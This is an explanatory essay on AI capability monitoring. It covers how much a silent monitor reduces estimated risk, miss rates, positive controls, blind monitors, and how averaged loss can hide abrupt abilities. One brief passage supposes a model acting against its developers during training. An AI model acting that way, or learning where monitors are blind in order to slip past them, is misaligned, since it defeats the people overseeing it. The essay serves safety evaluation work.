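# What it means when AI capability monitoring raises no warning

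## Capability monitoring and what counts as silence

Capability monitoring means measuring an AI model repeatedly, during and after training, for signs of abilities its developers want to know about. Most of the effort goes into abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. A *monitor* is any repeated measurement meant to signal that a model has, or will soon have, a given ability. It *fires* when the result crosses a level the evaluator has set. *Silence* means that a monitor ran and did not fire.

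A monitor's silence is more reassuring the lower its *miss rate*, the probability that it stays silent when the ability it monitors is present or about to appear. If a smoke detector reacts to only one fire in ten, its silence is very weak evidence that there is no fire.

### Training, loss, checkpoints and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a *weight*. In *pre-training*, the developer has the network predict each next *token* (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable, and each adjustment is called a *step*. Pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety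 Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. Then, in *post-training*, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples or rewards it for good answers, usually alternating this training with tests until the results are satisfactory.

The *loss* measures how wrong the model's predictions are. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The *loss curve* plots the loss against the number of training steps, and it typically falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

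A *checkpoint* is a copy of all the weights at one point in training. Evaluators can measure a model during training by loading checkpoints and testing them like finished models, so the spacing of checkpoints matters a good deal. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied induction heads, small parts of a network that let it continue a pattern it has met earlier in the same text. They trained models on a billion tokens and saved 30 checkpoints of each, the first after only 250,000 tokens. The publicly released OLMo models have their earliest checkpoint at 4 billion tokens. Induction heads have probably formed by then, so someone working from the OLMo checkpoints would probably find them in every one and miss their formation.

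A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right, and evaluators compare it with the score expected from guessing.

Developers need all this measurement because nobody writes abilities into a network by hand. They choose the data and the learning algorithm, then have to find out what the model can do. An explainer on emergence from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, repeats the phrase "discovered, not designed" to describe this. A recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do so, and the ability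 came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Companies and governments base release decisions partly on findings from capability monitoring. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first, to allow for capability assessments, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

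### Three kinds of monitor

Behavioural tests give the model tasks and score what it does. They include benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people search a model for weaknesses or harmful uses without a fixed list of tasks. Anthropic, for example, regularly runs its models against roughly a thousand open-source software projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the program executes. With one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points, the earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the third tier once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached the top tier on ten targets. Success on such a test is close to conclusive evidence of a capability, because the model has done the task. How much a failure shows depends heavily on *elicitation*, the evaluator's effort to get the model's best performance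 through prompting, tools or fine-tuning.

Training metrics are numbers that the developer logs during a training run. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes post-training work on the DeepSeek-V4 models, gives a typical example. Every 500 steps, the developers logged the loss, the gradient norm (roughly, how large a correction the algorithm computes at that step), a count of invalid numerical values and the efficiency of the hardware. They also logged a few small capability tests, including a syntax score on 200 Python problems. They wanted early notice of breakdowns and of skills the model was losing, and none of these metrics was meant to detect an ability that nobody expected. The loss is a poor substitute for a test of such abilities because it averages over everything the model is learning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that most abrupt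 gains in single abilities are too small to show on the loss curve, so a smooth curve is no evidence that no such gain occurred.

Some measurements are taken from the computation that produces a model's answers instead of from the answers themselves. Aoyama and colleagues, for example, test for induction heads, which are attention heads (components that determine which earlier tokens the network draws on) that have learned to continue patterns. They feed the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and compute how strongly each head attends, from a token in the second copy, to whatever followed that same token in the first. Induction heads score high. In the run they plot, this score rises sharply slightly before the model becomes accurate at completing the sequence. Because of gaps like this, researchers are interested in *precursors* (measurable things that appear before an ability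 and signal that it is coming) and *progress measures* (quantities computed from internals that track a mechanism as it forms). Nearly all the evidence that these give early warning, however, comes from analyzing runs after they finished.

### The present model and the next one

Evaluators use silence to answer two questions, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for the other. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) separates them by timing. The present-model question is whether this model has the ability, which an evaluator can investigate directly. The future-model question is whether the next model, or this one later in its training run, will have the ability, which an evaluator can only infer.

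Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing a current model can set a lower bound on its abilities but not an upper bound, because a model that fails a test might pass with further fine-tuning, better tools or a new way of prompting. They allow one partial exception for misuse by people, where evaluators need only be better than the likely attackers at getting the model to do dangerous work. That is possible in principle, though they doubt that current evaluations are good enough.

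Answering the question about future models requires a further assumption about the order in which abilities arrive. In the scheme Barnett and Thiergart describe, an evaluator treats a certain amount of further scaling as safe after each test that raises no warning. The evaluator's confidence falls as scaling continues, and the next test takes place before scaling reaches that limit. The scheme depends on a *safety buffer*, a margin between the capability level that triggers the monitor and the level regarded as dangerous. It fails if the margin is smaller than the evaluator believed, or if the warning sign and the dangerous ability arrive together, even when every test result was correct.

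In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. In the company's internal tests, the model's success rate at developing exploits unaided was near 0%. In one experiment it turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, announced the following month, it produced 181 working exploits. The near-zero score may have been a fair description of Opus 4.6, but it would have been useless as a forecast of what the next model could do.

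The same thing can happen during the development of a single model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds from public benchmark results that an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about as good at cybersecurity as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version released to partners in April was much stronger, roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some commentators who thought the model unremarkable had been looking at results for the early checkpoint.

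How much the future-model question matters depends on the danger. A thorough test after training is early enough to address misuse, because the developer can still decline to release the model. But if the model might act against its developers, training it and using it internally are already risky, and Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testing the finished model may come too late.

### Emergent abilities: abrupt, unpredicted, or both

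An *emergent ability* is one that is absent or unmeasurable in smaller or earlier models and present in larger or later ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the term, defining it by model size. One of its examples is a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then performance jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA jumped only at 68 billion, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task. Researchers dispute how much of the jump comes from all-or-nothing marking, but anyone who ran that benchmark on the smaller models alone got no warning from any of those runs.

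"Emergent" is commonly used to mean both abrupt and unpredicted, but these are separate properties. A *transition* is the stretch of training or scaling over which an ability goes from absent to usable. It is abrupt if it takes up a small part of the training run or of the range of model sizes, and unpredicted if no forecaster said beforehand, on grounds that held up, when the ability would appear.

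| | Predictable in advance | Not predicted |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt** | Formation of induction heads, from batch size and context size | Three-digit arithmetic in GPT-3, marked by exact answers |
| **Gradual** | Pre-training loss, which follows a regular curve over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale | Benchmark scores for 2022, which forecasters in 2021 put far too low |

The abrupt but predictable case is the least intuitive. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of training tokens at which induction heads form is close to

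N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38

where B is the batch size (how many stretches of text the model processes per step), C is the context size (how many tokens each stretch contains) and T is a constant of about 574,000. With a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the formula puts the transition at about 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed points correlate at 0.986, across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size itself made no significant difference. The researchers fitted the formula to runs they had already completed, so "predictable" is a fairer word than "predicted". Still, a developer who knew the formula could put checkpoints around the expected moment.

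The loss, in the gradual and predictable cell, is not an ability in the ordinary sense, and a developer who can predict it still does not know which tasks the model will be able to do. The forecasters in the opposite column misjudged how high scores would be a year later, an error that can occur without a jump. Abruptness and poor prediction also call for different remedies. More closely spaced checkpoints help to catch an abrupt transition, but they do not correct a forecast that gets the pace wrong.

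### Monitors that never ran and warnings that nobody heeded

A lack of warning doesn't count as silence if the model's capabilities weren't adequately measured, which is often the case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published safety frameworks of 12 companies. For rigour in capability evaluation, the scores range from 64% for Anthropic to 0% for Cohere. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less on whether they consider how later enhancements, such as fine-tuning and added tools, could raise a model's abilities. These scores rate documents, and a company may test more or less than its framework describes. But an outsider who hears "no warning" from a company that describes no test has learned almost nothing about the model.

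When a company doesn't publish a risk assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether it ran the assessment and found nothing, ran it and found something, or did not run it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss-of-control dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

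A monitor may also fire and have no effect. Barnett and Thiergart warn that once an evaluation triggers, a company has strong economic and political incentives to find a quick, incomplete fix, or to argue that the science of evaluation is too young to justify slowing down. If the developer adjusts the threshold or reclassifies the result, the final report may look as if the monitor had never fired. Warnings do sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

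An evaluator who sees no warning should therefore start with the checks that take little effort, because failing one of them can make the later checks pointless.

1. Confirm that the monitor ran, and ran on the checkpoint in question. A result for an earlier checkpoint is not a result for this one.
2. Read the raw scores against the threshold as it stood before the run, and look for a warning that somebody explained away. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers define both the acceptable range and the response to a breach in advance, which makes this check possible.
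3. Decide whether the silence has to answer the present-model question or the future-model question.
4. For the present model, find out whether the monitor would have fired had the ability been there. Relevant here are how fine the measurement is, how hard the evaluator tried to elicit the ability, and whether the monitor has ever fired on a model known to have it.
5. For a future model or the rest of the run, establish also how much *lead time* the monitor gives (how long before the ability appears it fires), and whether there has been a *recipe shift*, a change in data, architecture or training method since somebody calibrated it.
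6. Only then estimate the miss rate and decide how far the silence should lower the estimated risk.

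## How much a silent monitor should change an evaluator's mind

An evaluator who has ruled out the simple explanations for a monitor's silence still has to decide how far to lower the estimated risk. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability after an observation, gives the answer from three inputs: the probability the evaluator assigned to the ability before the monitor ran (the *prior*), the monitor's miss rate, and its *false-alarm rate*, which is the probability that it fires when the ability is neither present nor about to appear.

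### Deriving the rule

Call the prior p, the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f. Silence can come about in two ways. Either the ability is present and the monitor missed it, which has probability p × m, or the ability is absent and the monitor rightly did not fire, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − f). The probability that the ability is present, given silence, is the misses' share of the total:

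P(present | silence) = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Dividing the probability of a miss by the probability of a correct silence gives

odds after silence = odds before × m / (1 − f)

The multiplier depends only on the monitor's error rates. Two evaluators who agree on those rates should shrink their odds by the same factor after a silence, though they will still disagree if they started with different priors.

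Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some ability, and the monitor's false-alarm rate is 5%. Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability and 800 would not, and the monitor would stay silent on 760 of the 800. With a miss rate of 10% it would also stay silent on 20 of the 200, so 20 of the 780 silent results, or 2.6%, would come from models with the ability. Higher miss rates give much less reassurance:

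| Miss rate | Silence multiplies the odds by | Probability of the ability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 2.6% |
| 60% | 0.63 | 13.6% |
| 95% | 1.00 | 20% |

In the bottom row the monitor fires 5% of the time whether or not the ability is there, so its silence carries no information.

The false-alarm rate usually matters less than the miss rate. In the top row, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 30% moves the evaluator's estimate only from 2.6% to 3.4%. But a low miss rate is not enough by itself. A monitor that fires at random 90% of the time has a miss rate of only 10%, but its false-alarm rate is 90%, so the multiplier is 1 and the evaluator's estimate stays at 20%.

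### What is wrong and what is right in the slogan

If an alarm would raise an evaluator's probability, silence must lower it, so the common reply that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false as a general statement. The evaluator's probability before the monitor runs must equal the average of the two probabilities that might follow, weighted by how likely each result is. In the top row of the table, the monitor has a 22% chance of firing, which would raise the probability to 82%, and a 78% chance of staying silent, which would lower it to 2.6%. The weighted average is 20%, which is the probability the evaluator started with.

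The slogan is right that silence can mean little. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) used it to criticize doctors who read a statistically non-significant trial as proof that a treatment does not work. One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for variceal bleeding (bleeding from swollen veins). The trial's researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which left a 5% chance of a significant result even if a worthwhile difference existed. By convention, a trial also has about a 5% chance of a significant result when no difference exists. In monitoring terms, the miss rate was 95% and the false-alarm rate 5%, as in the bottom row of the table. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval (the range of differences compatible with the data) included differences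 in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Weak trials like this were common. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 "negative" trials from 1978–79, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. Of 24 trials of drugs that dissolve clots after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase, only five found a significant effect, but an analysis of all the trials together found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognise the drugs' value because most of the individual trials had come out "negative". If the trials were about equally sensitive, each had a miss rate of roughly 80%, so the 19 non-significant results were weak evidence against the drugs. The five significant results were far more than chance would produce.

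When someone reports no evidence of a link, Altman and Bland advise first asking whether there is any information at all. For an AI model, this means checking that a monitor ran.

Some philosophers think that probability does not capture everything scientists do with missing evidence. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* describes the "Probabilistic View", on which absence of evidence counts when finding evidence was highly expected. Researchers who study the distant past rely on the absence of evidence even though they seldom expect to find any, and Brewer argues that they are justified because doing so helps them investigate auxiliary hypotheses. This argument explains how silence can be useful, but it does not change the probability calculation. By Bayes' theorem, a monitor's silence is evidence that an ability is absent if silence is even slightly less likely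 when the ability is present. The argument does suggest that when silence is only weak evidence, a good use for it is to investigate the auxiliary hypothesis that the monitor works.

### Severity, and how close the monitor came to firing

A rival school of statistics makes much the same practical demand without using priors. According to Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. She calls this probability the test's *severity*. It measures how well the test probed the claim, and she is explicit that it does not measure how probable the claim is. When a monitor's silence is the only evidence that an ability is absent, the severity is the probability that the monitor would have fired had the ability been there, which is one minus the miss rate. Long before Mayo, Jerzy Neyman,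 a founder of modern hypothesis testing, thought it "a little rash" to count a hypothesis as confirmed because a test had failed to reject it. He first wanted to know that the test had a high chance, such as 95%, of detecting an error large enough to matter.

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, add a refinement useful for monitors. Their example is a test of whether an average, say of lead in blood, exceeds 12. It uses 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 2, giving a standard error of 0.2. The sample average is 12.3, below the alarm level of 12.4, and a "Ms Rosy" concludes that the true average is at most 12.1. But if the true average were 12.1, the sample average would exceed 12.3 only 16% of the time, so her claim passes with a severity of only 0.16. The claim that the true average is at most 13 passes with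 a severity of 0.9997.

A miss rate applies only to a particular level of ability. A benchmark that raises no warning can be good evidence that a model is not an expert at an attack, but almost no evidence that it is not a competent beginner. An evaluator who quotes one miss rate should say which level it refers to, and the level that matters is the one regarded as dangerous.

Mayo and Spanos also object to treating all results below the alarm level alike. In their example, the claim that the true average is at most 12.2 has a severity of 0.69 when the sample average is 12.10 but only 0.17 when it is 12.39, although neither result sets off the alarm. Suppose the true value is either 12, which is harmless, or 12.4, which is dangerous. By Bayes' theorem, someone who hears only that the alarm stayed silent should multiply the odds of danger by about 0.51. Someone who sees a sample average of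 12.10 should multiply them by 0.37, and someone who sees 12.39 should multiply them by 6.7, because that result is 6.7 times as likely if the true value is 12.4 as if it is 12. A result just below the alarm level can therefore be evidence of danger, which is a strong reason to ask for the raw score.

Mayo has two objections to *Bayes factors*, the ratios of probabilities, such as m / (1 − f), that Bayesians use to weigh two hypotheses. One is that they ignore how the tester selected the result. Suppose an evaluator builds three versions of a monitor, each with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, runs all three, and reports one that stayed silent. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one version stays silent is 27% when the ability is present and nearly 100% when it is absent. After such a report, the probability that the ability is present is 6.3%, but a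 reader who knew of only one version would calculate 2.6%. The remedy is to use the error rates of the whole procedure, including the choice of what to report.

Her other objection is that the two hypotheses compared may not cover all the possibilities. Seeing one white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis by an infinite ratio, but it does almost nothing to rule out that 30% are white. An evaluator makes the same mistake by comparing only "the model has the ability in the form the benchmark tests" with "the model does not have it at all". The model might have the ability in some other form, so the miss rate has to be an average over all the forms the ability could take.

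### When the monitor may be blind

So far the miss rate has been known, but in practice an evaluator is often unsure whether the monitor works. Suppose the miss rate is equally likely to be 10% or 95%, and the false-alarm rate is 5% either way. With a 95% miss rate the monitor is *blind*, meaning it fires equally often whether or not the ability is present.

If the monitor is silent once, the evaluator can average the two miss rates, which gives 52.5%. The odds then fall from 0.25 to 0.138, and the probability falls from 20% to 12.1%.

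It is tempting to run the monitor again and multiply by the same factor each time. Five silences would then bring the probability down to 1.3%. This is wrong, because the runs share a common doubt. A working monitor gets a fresh chance to catch the ability on each run, and a blind monitor stays blind. After n silences the correct multiplier is

½ × (0.10 / 0.95)^n + ½ × (0.95 / 0.95)^n

With repeated silences, the left-hand term shrinks quickly towards zero while the right-hand term stays at one half. After two silences, the probability is 11.2%, and more repeats cannot bring it below 11.1%.

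In general, if b is the probability that the monitor is blind, repeated silence cannot push the odds that the ability is present below b times the prior odds. With a prior of 20%, the floor is 2.4% if b is 10% and about 0.25% if b is 1%. Repeated silence does little to reduce b. In the example, the probability of blindness rises from 50% to about 55% after one silence and stays close to that after further silences, because a working monitor would also be silent most of the time if the ability were absent. A second, different monitor can lower the floor to the extent that the two are not blind in the same cases.

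To estimate b, it helps to list what would have to be true for the monitor to work. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the premises a developer needs in order to argue that an AI system is unable to cause a catastrophe. The developer must show that the system fails a set of proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, and the conclusion also depends on premises that this result does not establish. For example:

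- A system that could carry out the dangerous strategies would be able to do the proxy tasks.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do them.
- The testers are about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the users or the AI systems themselves.

Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure of each of these, the doubts are independent, and the test is blind if any one of them is false. Then b is 14%, and with a prior of 20% the floor is 3.4%. That is a substantial drop, but someone who considered only the system's hundreds of failures at the tasks might have expected the floor to be near zero.

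### Positive controls and the zero-events bound

An evaluator can directly test whether a monitor detects an ability by running it on models known to have that ability. Laboratory scientists call this a *positive control*. The share of these models for which the monitor raises no warning is an estimate of its miss rate.

One positive control can be more informative than any number of repeats. Suppose the monitor with an even chance of being blind fires on one model known to have the ability. A working monitor would do that 90% of the time and a blind one 5% of the time, so the odds that it works rise from 1:1 to 18:1. A single silence on the new model then leaves a 3.7% probability that it has the ability, compared with 12.1% without the control. The floor that repeated silences can approach falls from 11.1% to 1.3%.

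The right positive control depends on the question. For the present-model question, the controls are models known to have the ability now. Mythos Preview has in effect served as one for Anthropic's Firefox experiment, showing that the test registers the ability when a model has a great deal of it. This one strong case does not establish how often the test would miss the ability in a weaker model. For the future-model question, the controls are training runs or model series in which the ability later appeared, and the monitor counts as having caught one only if it raised a warning before the ability appeared.

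Suppose a monitor catches every known case. The estimated miss rate is then zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is m and the n cases are independent, the chance of catching all of them is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is close to 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" in their 1983 paper *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their endoscopic operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 3% at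 this level of confidence.

The formula can be applied to a result from AI research. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small two-layer language models that differed only in their random seeds, and all of them formed induction heads. The monitor tracked attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token, a component that induction heads build on. It fired before the induction ability appeared in all 30 runs, which still allows a miss rate of up to 9.5%. It never fired on 15 other runs built so that the ability could not form, which allows a false-alarm rate of up to 18%.

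The table below applies the formula to the earlier example, with a prior of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The two right-hand columns use the average miss rate instead of the upper bound. If every miss rate between 0 and 100% was equally plausible beforehand, the average after n catches and no misses is 1 / (n + 2).

| Known cases, all caught | 95% upper bound on miss rate | Probability after one silence, using the bound | Average miss rate | Probability after one silence, using the average |
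|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 33% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 63% | 14.3% | 20% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 26% | 6.4% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

An evaluator choosing which columns to use has reason to be wary of the bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire when the numbers go into further calculations. In the top row, taking the bound at face value makes silence worthless as evidence after one successful control, even though that control is a real sign that the monitor works. The paper recommends being "candid" instead, by putting all the available information into the prior and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through the calculation.

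Updating on a single silence with Bayes' theorem requires the average miss rate, which depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. Assuming that every miss rate is equally plausible gives no special weight to the possibility that the monitor misses everything. An evaluator with a specific reason to suspect this should assign that possibility its own probability, as in the half-and-half example. The bound is still worth reporting because anyone can check it without sharing the evaluator's beliefs.

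### The same problem in ultra-reliable software

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants had to work out how much evidence an absence of failures provides long before AI evaluators did. They also had to meet extreme standards. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation.

Testing cannot demonstrate that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) calculates how long such a test would take. The system would run for about ten billion hours between failures on average, so testing one copy would take more than 1.1 million years to show a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies side by side would take 114 years. The paper identifies one theoretical exception,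 software that receives inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. Calendar time matters only because it limits how many separate trials a tester can run.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayes' theorem to address this question in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for some period without failing should expect an even chance of a failure within another period of the same length. After a thousand hours without failure, this observer's median estimate of the time to the next failure is therefore about a thousand hours. Someone who needs a median of a million hours but is prepared to test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before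 the test begins. That belief might be justified, but it would need its own scientific grounds.

Evaluators of AI monitors don't need to show a miss rate as low as one in a billion. If a monitor catches all of 29 known cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate falls below 10%, and with 299 cases it falls below 1%. But cases are hard to find, because an evaluator needs more models that have the ability, whereas an engineer testing a program can simply generate more inputs. As Howe notes, a frontier developer has only one training run to study. A claim that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of dangerous abilities is therefore likely to depend mostly on prior belief, and the evaluator should be able to explain the basis for that belief.

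In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reported that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts then became more important, such as whether the software that ran the tests and the "oracle" that judged the answers were completely trustworthy. The 11.1% floor reflects the same effect, since more runs remove the uncertainty that comes from having few runs but not the uncertainty about the measuring equipment.

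### Why a measured miss rate may not carry over

Every estimate of a miss rate comes from abilities people already knew about. An evaluator who applies that estimate to a new ability has to assume that the new ability resembles the known ones, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

The known cases used to estimate a monitor's miss rate are a biased sample. Evaluators know only about abilities that some test or incident revealed, so the estimate leaves out abilities that every test missed. If the monitor resembles the tests that revealed the known cases, it will tend to catch those cases, and its measured miss rate will be too low.

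Planted abilities avoid part of this problem. A developer can deliberately train an ability into a model and then check whether the monitor detects it. Because the developer put the ability there, no other test is needed to confirm it. But deliberate training may produce an ability that is stronger, narrower or easier to trigger than one that arises as a by-product of general training. If the training examples resemble the monitor's own tasks, that resemblance alone will make the ability easy to detect. Catching planted abilities shows that the monitor can detect something, but the miss rate measured on them is most reliable for abilities planted in the same way.

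Another weakness is that Howe's 30 runs were not fully independent. They used the same architecture, data and ability, with different random seeds. They are good evidence about another run of the same kind, but they are closer to one case than to thirty as evidence about whether this style of monitoring would catch a different ability. Littlewood and Strigini made the same distinction for software. When engineers draw conclusions about a new product from past ones, their sample may be too small, and the new product may also not belong to the population they sampled. Littlewood and Strigini saw no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and the similarity between two abilities of a neural network seems at least as hard to measure.

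A change in training method can also stop a working monitor from giving warning, as Howe's experiments on small networks show. In some of them, the networks first memorised their training examples and only much later learned the general rule. A monitor combining several signals gave a median of 10,400 training steps' warning of this change, with few false alarms. Howe then tested it on runs with altered training, in which the overall size of the weights no longer tracked progress. The monitor's advance warning collapsed because the alteration disrupted the signals that had kept its false alarms down. A simpler measurement of what the network had learned still gave thousands of steps' warning, but it raised more false alarms in other settings. Thresholds fitted on either of Howe's two task domains also failed on the other. The networks were small and the tasks simple, so the numbers will not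 transfer to large models. But a developer whose monitor has a good record on earlier models should expect that record to be least reliable just after a change in the training method.

An evaluator can allow for some of this by counting the abilities a method has worked on, rather than the individual controls. Suppose a developer has used the same monitoring method on three different abilities and it worked each time, with dozens of successful controls for each. When the evaluator estimates whether the method will work on a fourth ability, n is three. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development method that has succeeded n times out of n, starting from ignorance. The chance of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2), which here is four in five. If failure would mean a blind monitor, b is 20%, and with a prior of 20%, no number of silent runs can bring the probability of the new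 ability below 4.8%. Littlewood and Strigini thought the assumptions behind such a calculation were probably optimistic, since a new project is seldom as similar to the old ones as the formula assumes. To get below 4.8%, the evaluator needs a positive control for the new ability itself, or some reason besides the method's record on the other three to expect the monitor to work.

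## When the measurement is too coarse to show the change

An evaluator can sometimes tell from simple arithmetic that a monitor will miss an ability. The monitor runs as designed and its numbers are accurate, but they hardly depend on the ability. An average may dilute the change, the score may already be at its minimum or maximum, or the whole change may happen between two measurements.

### Averages that dilute a change

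Suppose a model learns a skill that helps it predict one token in 10,000, and its loss on those tokens falls by 2 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, as in the earlier figures.) That is a large improvement, enough, for example, to raise the probability the model gives the correct token from 10% to 74%. But the average loss across all tokens falls by only 0.0002 nats.

If per-token losses have a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average over 100 million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.0002 nats, as large as the change. Testing both checkpoints on the same text removes much of this noise. But the average also falls because of everything else the model learned between checkpoints, and the total drop doesn't show how much each skill contributed.

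Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that this kind of dilution explains how the loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. In their model, knowledge and skills come in indivisible pieces called *quanta*, and a network has either learned a given quantum or not. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. The share of tokens on which the k-th quantum helps follows a power law:

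p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that use it, the loss still to be removed after the model has learned n quanta is proportional to n^−α. Learning each quantum causes a sudden drop in loss, but the drops are so small and numerous that the loss curve looks smooth.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for Pythia, a family of publicly released language models. The formula then implies that the most useful quantum helps on about 8% of tokens and the 475th helps on roughly one token in 10,000. A large model presumably learns far more than 475 skills, so most of them would move the average even less than the one in the example.

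To check that the mechanism can work, they trained small networks on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask the network had to decide whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly.

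The evidence from real language models is less clear. In Pythia, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but more often it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens draw on several quanta, and they left a detailed test of the theory to future work. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports part of the theory by deriving a power law of subtasks from a model of the training data, but it suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. An evaluator doesn't have to settle this question, because an average dilutes a gradual improvement on one token in 10,000 just as much as a sudden one.

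The obvious remedy is to measure the ability separately. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues did this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) for *in-context learning*, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. Their score is the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many passages. It becomes more negative as the model gets better at using context. They followed 34 models through training. In language models of every size with more than one layer, the score changed abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. The models acquired most of their in-context learning in that short period. The same event appears as only a small bump on the curve of total loss.

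The score and the total loss come from the same per-token losses. Subtracting the loss at one position from the loss at the other cancels much of what helps both equally, such as a better vocabulary, so the score depends mainly on context. In-context learning helps with most kinds of text but produced only a bump in the total loss, so a narrow skill would probably produce no visible change. Olsson and colleagues could isolate in-context learning only because they had already decided what to measure.

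*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for transitions without choosing a skill first. Its method, POLCA, splits each change in the loss by predicted token and by the direction in which the weights moved, using the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply. For each direction, POLCA adds up how much the movement lowered the loss on each token, then groups tokens whose totals follow similar curves over training. Tokens that improve together along one direction probably depend on a shared skill.

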